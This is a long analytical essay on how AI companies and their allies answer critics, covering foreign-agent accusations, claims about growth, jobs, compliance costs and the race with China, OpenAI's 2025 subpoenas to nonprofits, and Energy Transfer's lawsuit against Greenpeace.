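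Critics of the administration connected the two events. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, reports that the government has "declared war" on opponents of AI. He concedes that the notice identifies no specific protests, and infers its target from the timing and from Cotton's earlier letter. His suspicion is reasonable, but activists in *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement, 2026) thought the notice was aimed at protests over Iran and Cuba. Klippenstein also writes as if anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals must notify the government, but the duty applies only to someone who acts as that power's agent.

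That condition protects ordinary critics, though not as firmly as it could. *FARA's Future*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale published on Mondaq, explains that FARA covers people who act at a foreign principal's "order, request, or under the direction or control". A federal appeals court said in 1982 that "request" means something between a command and a plea. A resident who dislikes a data centre for the same reasons as a Chinese newspaper has received no request. An American nonprofit whose foreign donor suggests a campaign might need a lawyer to be sure whether it has.

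A recent case shows the kind of evidence prosecutors usually have. In May 2026 Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China. She admitted in her plea agreement that, before she became mayor, she had worked under the direction of Chinese officials on a website that published material on their instructions. Nobody has published similar evidence about opponents of data centres. In February 2025 the department said it would limit criminal cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage, though WilmerHale thinks the notice may mean that enforcement is about to increase.

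On 22 September, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, the House Republicans who chair the committees on taxation and on China, asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate whether nonprofits in Singham's network had used their tax exemption to serve foreign interests. RedState, a conservative site that supports the inquiry, quoted Smith as saying, "This is not an organic grassroots movement." Unlike Smith, it also pointed out that OpenAI had not described ordinary opposition as foreign-directed. The Wisconsin group's reaction suggests a risk that people with no foreign ties will become nervous about protesting, even if the government never charges them.

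### Earlier accusations of foreign backing

Accusations like these are much older than AI. In August 1962, shortly before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* came out as a book, a lawyer for Velsicol, which made two of the pesticides she discussed, wrote to her publisher, Houghton Mifflin. He disputed her account of the company's products, which was fair enough. He also warned of "sinister influences" that wanted to reduce the use of farm chemicals so that the West's food supply would shrink to the level of the communist East's. He offered no evidence linking Carson to communists. The publisher had an independent toxicologist check her account and went ahead with publication. In May 1963, President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her warnings.

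Canada's government accused its critics of taking foreign money, and some of them had taken it. In January 2012, as hearings began on an oil pipeline to the Pacific, the natural resources minister, Joe Oliver, wrote in an open letter that "radical groups" were using foreign funding to undermine the national interest. The federal government then paid for extra audits of charities' political activities. In 2019 Alberta's government set up a public inquiry under Steve Allan, a forensic accountant, which had two years to find out how much foreign money there was.

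Allan's report came out in October 2021. His accountants found that foreign donors had given about C$1.3 billion to Canadian environmental work between 2003 and 2019. They could tie only about C$54 million of that, or around C$3 million a year, to campaigns against Alberta's oil and gas. Allan found no wrongdoing by any person or organisation, and wrote that the campaigners had exercised their right to free speech. He could not conclude that the campaigns alone had delayed or cancelled any project. The $2 billion in Cotton's letter is also a total for broad causes that people quote as if it paid for one campaign.

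India went further. In June 2014 the press obtained a report in which the Intelligence Bureau, the domestic intelligence agency, claimed that foreign-funded groups, including Greenpeace, were cutting annual economic growth by two to three percentage points through campaigns against coal, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The economy was then growing at about 5% a year, so the agency was blaming a few nonprofits for a very large loss. The government blocked foreign money due to Greenpeace India, and in January 2015 the Delhi High Court ordered officials to release it. In April the government suspended the group's licence to receive foreign money and froze its bank accounts, including those holding Indian donations. Greenpeace India said that about 70% of its income came from Indians.

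Officials also stopped one of its campaigners, Priya Pillai, from boarding a flight to London in January 2015. She had planned to tell British members of parliament about a proposed coal mine in the Mahan forest. In March the Delhi High Court ruled that the government could not keep her in the country for holding views that differed from its own. By then India's Supreme Court had cancelled the mine's allocation and more than 200 others because the government had handed them out arbitrarily.

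## Do the appeals to jobs, growth and the race with China hold up?

India's Intelligence Bureau accused Greenpeace of slowing the economy as well as taking foreign money. AI developers and their allies make similar economic complaints. These deserve a closer look than accusations about motives, because they could be true even if every critic is sincere and independent. The four main claims are that AI brings growth and jobs, that regulation is costly and hurts small firms most, that companies could not cope with fifty different state laws, and that slowing down would let China take the lead. Someone could accept one of these and reject the rest.

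### Growth so far

The growth argument is strongest when it is about the future. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, notes that American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 but by only 1.6% a year since. Output per hour doubles in about 30 years at the old rate and about 44 at the new one. Few policies could match the benefit of returning to the old rate. ITIF thinks AI might help with this if the country is lucky, but does not expect a revolution.

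Others expect larger gains sooner. David Sacks predicted that AI would add two percentage points to American growth in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*. The same article shows why such figures mislead. Spending on computers accounted for 1.7 points of the first quarter's 2% annualised growth, but only 0.4 points after subtracting imports. Much of the money buys advanced chips from Asia, which add to Taiwan's output rather than America's.

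Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, did the calculation more fully in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports made up about one percentage point of this. He estimates that the buildout alone has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year. Adding the stock market boom that came with it brings the gain to about 0.6%, and takes about 0.3 percentage points off the unemployment rate.

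This is one model, as Furman says, and it leaves out any gain in productivity. He believes a small gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his view that the payoff started in 2025. By contrast, four Federal Reserve economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, attribute most of the recent pickup in productivity to causes older than generative AI, though they too think large and lasting effects are likely.

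The boom also has costs. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips and some other goods enough to increase overall inflation. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, finds that buyers of consumer electronics are now paying part of the increase. Furman adds that the economy was already near full employment, so part of the extra demand pushes up interest rates and reduces housing and other investment.

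The industry is probably right that AI could make people much richer, and many safety critics agree, but the industry's allies have overstated how much richer AI has made people so far. Growth is a reason to oppose a particular rule only if the rule would slow it, so the more important question is whether it would, and by how much.

### Jobs

The title of a 2026 Andreessen Horowitz post called the AI job apocalypse "a complete fantasy". *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) contrasts that claim with reports of job losses among recent graduates. People in the industry also disagree about the threat to jobs, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

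In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. The entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but had barely changed in the wider economy.

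The 1.5 million figure comes from comparing actual employment with the 2005 to 2019 trend, so it includes the effects of everything that has changed since then. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree. The timing also suggests that AI is not the whole explanation. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, and Carollo and colleagues found that even in 2026 most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

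*New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (North Dallas Gazette, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Maryland and the data company LinkUp analysed 155 million American job postings since 2018 and found no link between AI adoption and falling demand for workers. However, job postings don't measure actual hiring, and an average over the whole economy could hide losses in a few occupations. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects so far as small and mixed, with some sign of harm to people early in their careers. A better test would track junior hiring at similar firms that adopted AI at different times. The evidence so far supports neither the phrase "complete fantasy" nor any claim that AI has already destroyed 1.5 million jobs.

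### What one data centre brings

Local officials hear a more concrete version of the growth argument. In December 2024 Meta announced a $10 billion data centre in Richland Parish, a poor rural part of Louisiana with about 20,000 residents. It promised at least 500 permanent jobs and expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak. That comes to $20 million of investment for each permanent job. Five hundred jobs would matter a great deal in Richland Parish, but for a country this would be an extremely expensive way to create jobs. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that a typical data centre has only about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors.

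The tax benefit depends on how much tax officials waive. Louisiana exempts the equipment in large data centres from sales tax. The following figures are assumptions for illustration, not Meta's actual terms. If $6 billion of the $10 billion goes on exempt equipment and the state's rate is 5%, the state would forgo $300 million, and more whenever the company replaces its servers. If property tax would normally be 1% of the centre's value and local officials waive 80% of it, they would still collect $20 million a year, or about $1,000 per resident.

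So a parish can gain a lot from a project that loses the state money. Whether the state loses depends on whether the company would have come without the exemption. If the chance of that was 10%, the expected loss is $30 million, and if it was 50%, the expected loss is $150 million. Nobody observes this probability, and companies have good reason to make it look small. Good Jobs First, a group that monitors subsidies, reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year to such exemptions. Texas had raised its forecast of one year's losses from $130 million to $1 billion.

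Electricity bills are the most common complaint, and whether it is justified varies by region. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to one year's cost of reserving enough generating capacity. PJM's customers use about 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so this adds a little over one cent per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month if suppliers spread the cost evenly.

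That estimate does not apply to every state. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that average prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew. A grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, but one that is short of power plants has to pay for new ones. In Louisiana, regulators approved three new gas plants in August 2025, mainly to supply Meta. Meta's contract lasts 15 years and gas plants usually run for 30 or more, so other customers could pay part of the plants' cost.

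Companies can fix much of this. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay rates that cover the full cost of its power and to stop asking local governments for property tax cuts. If a regulator enforces it, such a promise is a better answer to residents than a forecast of national growth.

### What safety rules cost, and who pays

Business groups have made the cost argument about nearly every AI bill. CalChamber (2024) said that SB 1047 created "significant regulatory uncertainty and therefore high compliance costs". Dickinson (2026) gives the argument more theoretical support in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it, and that big companies will shape those rules to suit themselves, so a law meant to restrain Google could end up protecting it from competitors. He concludes that general laws on fraud,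 negligence and contract usually do better.

Whether this happens depends largely on whom a law covers. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which costs at least tens of millions of dollars in computing. The law's main duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers can meet the duty to report on each new model by including the information in the document they already publish at release. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds.

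Official figures for the cost of complying with either law are hard to find, but a 2024 Commerce Department proposal allows a rough comparison. The department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year among the 15 companies it might have covered, which gives 333 hours each. At $150 an hour, this is about $50,000 a year, or 0.01% of $500 million. Industry groups objected that the estimate was much too low. The highest figure Rinehart quotes, from the head of a payments company, is $815,500 a year, or 0.16% of $500 million.

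These sums cover paperwork, not what a developer would lose by delaying a model after a bad test result, which could be far more. But SB 53 lets the developer decide whether to delay, so the loss would come from following its own safety plan.

The argument is much stronger against broad laws. When California extended its privacy rules to cover risk assessments, automated decisions and cybersecurity audits, the state's economists estimated a first-year cost of about $3.4 billion across as many as 52,000 businesses. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill*, estimates that another California bill on automated decisions would cost a firm between $2 million and $6 million over a decade. He got these numbers by asking four language models, so they are little more than informed guesses. His complaint about the bill's scope is easier to check, since the state's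 water board had warned that the bill might cover Excel workbooks.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. That is an upper limit for firms that start with no quality controls, and it concerns high-risk uses such as hiring software, which the American frontier laws do not regulate.

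The same trade groups nevertheless opposed both kinds of law. Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, among the opponents of SB 53. Some opponents may not have had time to respond to the last amendments. Still, concern for small firms is a poor reason to oppose a bill whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue.

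### Forecasts of cost that proved wrong, and right

In 1990 Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit, because it caused acid rain. Each plant needed an allowance for every ton it emitted, and plants could buy and sell allowances. Price forecasts ranged from a few hundred dollars to about $1,500, and the electricity industry's were the highest. At the first auction, in 1993, allowances sold for around $150, and by 1996 they cost less than $70.

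People who think industries exaggerate often cite this example, and they are mostly right to. But railway deregulation, which had nothing to do with the law, had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. Some utilities had also installed expensive equipment because they believed the high forecasts, which left a surplus of allowances, so the allowance price understates what companies spent. The price passed $1,500 in late 2005, when traders expected a much stricter rule. The industry's forecast was therefore far too high for the law Congress passed, though it was about right for a harsher one.

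Overestimates of regulatory costs seem to be common. In 2000, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, compared the predicted and actual costs of more than two dozen regulations. They found that forecasters had overestimated total costs far more often than they had underestimated them.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, is a good example for the other side. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues estimated in 2022 that it drove about a third of the apps on Google's store out of the market and halved the launch of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have deserved to go, but it is hard to believe they all did. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers after the law took effect, and that Google lost less business than its smaller rivals, which bears out Dickinson's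 fear about big companies.

The GDPR applies to businesses of almost any size, while the acid rain programme covered only 110 power plants at first and let each choose how to comply. SB 53 looks more like the acid rain programme in both its narrow coverage and its flexibility. A state law that covered every business using AI to make decisions would look more like the GDPR, and critics who want one should expect it to have economic costs.

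### Fifty sets of rules

In 2026, the tech trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill the legislature had passed. CCIA wrote that the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The governor signed it anyway. CCIA had counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law.

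The best example of a real conflict comes from outside frontier AI. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December 2026 that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Hiring more lawyers does not help a company obey two laws that contradict each other. Schruers argued that small businesses suffer most from such inconsistencies and may withdraw from some states.

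Laws that differ only in strictness are a smaller problem, since a company can follow the strictest. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. New York also fines repeat offenders up to $3 million, three times California's limit. It lets regulators write further rules too, which could make the two laws diverge later.

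So far the states' rules have been growing more alike. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes changes New York made after its legislature passed the act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety plan and to assess and reduce risks. The most demanding ideas, such as SB 1047's shutdown requirement, have mostly disappeared. The clearest exception is Illinois, which requires independent audits.

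The industry's remedy is federal preemption, a national law or order that overrides state laws. CCIA estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which CCIA expects because it assumes companies would adopt AI faster. No independent body has confirmed that assumption, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act regulates the businesses that would adopt AI.

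A desire for uniform rules also cannot explain every form the demand has taken. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have blocked state laws without putting a national standard in their place. President Trump's order of December 2025 created the Justice Department's task force and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House did ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but the patchwork argument gives no reason to make the standard weak, since a strict national law would be just as uniform.

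The details are now in dispute in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for developers of the largest models. In November the Democrat, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline that would keep stricter state laws and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), override only weaker ones. Developers would then know the minimum requirements in every state, but they would still have to track legislation in all fifty.

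PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the bipartisan National Governors Association proposed dividing responsibility for AI in November. Washington would handle risks of national and international scope, and states would govern the uses of AI in areas they already oversee. This seems a sensible compromise because catastrophic risks cross state borders, but it would fail if Congress blocked the states from regulating AI and then passed nothing itself.

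### The race with China

Marc Andreessen put the argument about China bluntly in his 2023 essay: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". President Trump's administration has made winning this race the centre of its AI policy, and its 2025 action plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". A careful advocate would say that advanced AI may decide which country is strongest, that China's government would use it to control people at home and coerce others abroad, and that rules binding only American companies would shrink their lead without making anyone safer. This is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone.

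The race with China is a weak argument against most of the rules that legislators have passed, because its strength depends on how much each rule would delay American developers. Suppose the American lead is six months. SB 53 requires developers to file documents but not to get approval before a release, so it should use up almost none of that lead. A compulsory 30-day outside test would delay a release by a month at most, and by less if it overlapped with the developer's own testing. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for in 2023 would use up the whole lead if China carried on. People who make the same argument about China against all three measures ignore these differences.

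Some safety rules would protect America's lead over China. A Chinese laboratory that stole the weights of an American model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, would catch up almost immediately. CSIS found that nearly all the frameworks it compared require developers to guard against such theft.

The administration has also acted as though the race does not always come first. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. There is a case for such sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of an earlier, weaker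 chip that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #62*). But computing power is one of the main things Chinese laboratories lack, so anyone who thinks a safety report endangers the American lead ought to be far more worried about approving the sale of 880,000 chips.

The government has also restrained American developers when it thought the danger was real. After Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of flaws in major operating systems, the White House considered requiring reviews of such models before release. It settled for a voluntary scheme, but in June 2026 it blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model.

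The argument also assumes that China would not slow down. Its government signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, alongside the United States and Britain. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver needs working brakes before accelerating with confidence. A safety framework that Chinese authorities backed later that year listed loss of human control among AI's risks. Public chatbots in China must pass a government security assessment before launch, which is stricter than anything in SB 53, though censorship is a large part of its purpose.

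These statements are easy to make, and in August 2025 the same government set targets for spreading AI through most of the economy by 2030, so they don't show that China would accept a slowdown. But given these statements, it is a mistake to assume China would refuse when nobody has made it a specific offer.

The deepest disagreement is about what the winner of the race would get. Andreessen thinks AI does what its owners want, so it matters enormously whether the owners are American or Chinese. Geoffrey Hinton and others think nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than humans, so being first could be as bad as being second. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 1% should worry mainly about China, while someone who puts it at 50% should want both countries to stop. Both should prefer a verified agreement to a unilateral pause. Much therefore depends on whether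 inspectors could detect cheating, for example by tracking chips or the power that data centres use.

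## When do companies use legal and employment pressure?

Legal and employment pressure makes it riskier for critics to speak, whereas arguments about jobs and China are meant to change what the public believes. Companies also have ordinary reasons to collect evidence for a lawsuit or dismiss an employee, so it takes some care to tell pressure from routine business. OpenAI has faced accusations of such pressure over subpoenas it sent to nonprofits in 2025 and its dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026.

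### SLAPPs and discovery

A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a lawsuit that silences the defendant through the cost of fighting it, whether or not the claim has merit. George Pring and Penelope Canan, a law professor and a sociologist at the University of Denver, coined the term in the 1980s. Most of the defendants they studied eventually won, but the average case took more than three years, and by then the landfill or housing estate a defendant had opposed might already have been built.

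More than thirty US states have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). In California, a defendant can ask a judge early in the case to strike out a suit over public speech. The request usually pauses the expensive stages of the case, and the plaintiff has to show that its claim has some merit. If it can't, it pays the defendant's legal fees.

During the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and can use subpoenas to demand them from people outside the case. In federal court, a lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge. The lawyer may ask only for material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, and must take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden or expense. If the recipient objects in writing, the lawyer needs a judge's order to get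 the material.

A subpoena is not a SLAPP, since the recipient is not a defendant and cannot end up owing damages. But a recipient who doesn't know the rules may spend weeks searching old emails, or hand over things the sender had no right to see, when they might have been able to refuse fairly cheaply.

### The OpenAI subpoenas

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission to become an ordinary business. In February 2025 he made an unsolicited $97.4 billion offer for the company, which OpenAI called a sham designed to obstruct its fundraising. OpenAI filed counterclaims, and in August a judge allowed them to proceed, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI then had a legitimate reason to look for evidence that Musk was organising a campaign against it.

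OpenAI sought evidence from its nonprofit critics. Hayden Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that at least seven groups said they had received subpoenas: Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. OpenAI also subpoenaed some of the people who ran them.

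Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests to Encode, and *OpenAI #15*, from the newsletter thezvi, went through them one by one. Six concerned Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or attempts to buy OpenAI, and two of these also covered the Future of Life Institute. The other three were not limited to these subjects. In them, OpenAI asked for the names of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates, every document about OpenAI's governance or structure, and every document about SB 53, a bill that Encode was supporting and legislators were still debating.

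Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy arrived with the papers. Encode, which had three full-time employees, found a lawyer who worked for free. Encode replied that it had no funding from Musk and would not hand over any documents. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that OpenAI had not responded since. He kept quiet about the SB 53 request until Governor Newsom had signed the bill, because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to overshadow the bill.

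Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, was travelling when a process server knocked at his home in Oklahoma. His subpoena demanded all his funding sources and everything he had about OpenAI's governance, but did not mention SB 53. Johnston said this amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Some of those former employees had talked to him in confidence. Lawyers told him he did not have to produce it all, and he did not.

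He then tried to buy insurance against legal costs, and every insurer he approached refused him. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Insurers are wary of customers who are already in a legal dispute, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI influenced their decisions. But the subpoena left a one-employee watchdog less able to survive another legal threat.

Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments on how to harmonise it with other standards. That description is generous, because OpenAI's letter to Newsom's office had asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice.

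Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Goldman reported that Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the subpoenas did not look good and that saying so might put his career at risk. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought OpenAI could fight him using public material and should avoid becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

### What the court decided

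No judge seems to have ruled on the nonprofits' subpoenas. The closest ruling concerned Musk's offer to buy OpenAI. In July 2025 the court treated the offer as a relevant subject for discovery, according to Quartz's account of OpenAI's filings. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in late August a magistrate judge blocked further discovery into the offer and any role Meta played in it, at least temporarily. The judge had become concerned about how much OpenAI was trying to obtain on the grounds that the offer was relevant.

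Calvin was fair to say the judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery, but some of his supporters wrote as if the judge had condemned the demands on charities. The ruling did affect those demands indirectly, because one of the requests to Encode was about the same offer. Otherwise the matter ended without a decision. Kwon wrote in October that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond on the rest, and that discovery had closed.

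In May 2026, an advisory jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to DW. Musk said he would appeal. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that jurors never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct should count against him. OpenAI therefore won on a point unrelated to the nonprofits' files, although its lawyers could not have been sure in 2025 that the case would be decided on timing.

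### Ordinary discovery or intimidation?

To tell ordinary discovery from intimidation, it helps to look at whether the requests are relevant to the case, how broad they are, whether their cost is proportionate to their likely value, and how the company chose its targets.

OpenAI's questions about Musk were relevant because its counterclaims accused him of harassing the company, and secretly funding its critics would have been part of that. The request for everything about SB 53 was not relevant, because Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with the bill and another part of the same request already covered his involvement in it. Kwon weakened his own defence by insisting that the subpoena was not about SB 53 while saying in the same statement that OpenAI had long been asking who funded Encode's work on the bill.

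Kwon responded to criticism of the requests' breadth by saying that "all documents" is standard language, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down. Lawyers do draft requests this way, but a small charity has to pay for the negotiation, and the objection was to the subjects of the requests as much as to the word "all". Political groups also have some constitutional protection against such requests. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to reveal its members, because exposure would deter people from joining. Courts have since applied similar reasoning to donors and to campaigners' private messages.

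The subpoenas look worst on proportionality. Calvin thought that free legal help had saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project took in less than $75,000 in 2024, so a $30,000 legal bill would have used up more than 40% of that year's income. OpenAI could have learned much of what it wanted without the subpoenas. Encode had named its funders in its brief, The Midas Project's tax filing showed how little money it had, and the San Francisco Foundation says it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Hayden Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

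The choice of targets also counts against OpenAI. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case but Ekō, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not. All four had campaigned against the restructuring. Kwon more or less confirmed this when he explained that the other groups had also opposed it and might in theory have Musk's backing. By that standard, OpenAI could suspect anyone who agreed with Musk about the restructuring, including a large part of the AI safety field. It had better grounds for asking the Future of Life Institute, which had received money from Musk, though a decade earlier.

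Two other complaints are weaker. One is that it was menacing to send a deputy to someone's door, but Kwon said that deputies often work part-time as process servers and that this one had called ahead. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Musk's side tried 11 times to serve a former OpenAI executive in person, so both sides in the case were serving papers this way. The other is Johnston's suspicion that OpenAI wanted to bury his group in paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided on the restructuring. That would have helped OpenAI, but the company also had to gather its evidence before the trial in spring 2026.

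The open-ended requests in Encode's subpoena went well beyond questions about Musk, which would have been ordinary discovery. Sending such requests to several groups that had no part in the case makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. Still, the journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who are always this aggressive and failed to supervise them. Lee, who has covered such cases for 20 years, could not recall another company behaving this way. Kwon could have blamed the lawyers and apologised, but he defended the requests.

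OpenAI is also a possible donor to the groups. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the subpoenas are one reason nonprofit leaders remain uneasy about OpenAI's foundation, which has about $130 billion in assets and shares all but one of its board members with the company.

### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

The legal risk is much greater when a company sues its critics outright. Energy Transfer built the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which drew large protests near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota in 2016 and 2017. It sued Greenpeace in federal court in 2017 under an anti-racketeering law. A judge dismissed the case in 2019, and within days the company filed a new one in a North Dakota state court. The state had no anti-SLAPP law, so Greenpeace could not use one to end the case early.

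In March 2025 a jury ordered three Greenpeace organisations to pay the pipeline company Energy Transfer about $667 million, finding that they had incited illegal acts against the company and published false statements that damaged its reputation. Judge James Gion later cut the award to $345 million. On 2 November 2026 he refused to order a new trial, and Greenpeace said it would appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026).

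Greenpeace (2026) calls Energy Transfer's lawsuit against it a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation). Its best evidence is a 2017 television interview in which Kelcy Warren, who ran Energy Transfer, said that money was not his main aim and that he wanted to send a message. The company responds that jurors heard more than three weeks of evidence and unanimously found Greenpeace responsible.

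Whether the verdict settles if the suit was a SLAPP depends on the definition. Anti-SLAPP laws target suits without merit, and a unanimous verdict is good evidence of merit unless a higher court overturns it. But a suit with merit can still punish a defendant far more than the wrong deserves. Greenpeace's complaint about the jury also deserves some weight, because many people in Morton County had bad memories of the protests and the local economy depends on energy. Gion replied that every juror had sworn to be impartial, but people are poor judges of their own bias. He also worried that a second trial in Fargo could delay other cases there for years, but that is a matter of convenience.

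A larger issue for protest movements is how far they are liable for what other people do. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that the leaders of a civil rights boycott in Mississippi were not liable for violence by others unless they had authorised, directed or incited it. Greenpeace says that Indigenous activists led the pipeline protests and that its own part was small. If the verdict against Greenpeace stands, groups that support other people's demonstrations will have to consider what a local jury might make them pay. PauseAI and Stop AI would have particular reason to worry, because a man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's house had used their forums.

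Greenpeace International has also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, accusing it of abusing the American courts. In August 2026 Gion ordered the organisation to withdraw any claim in the Dutch case that the North Dakota suit lacked a legal foundation, and barred it from seeking money to offset the verdict. A European anti-SLAPP claim therefore offers less protection than campaigners had hoped.

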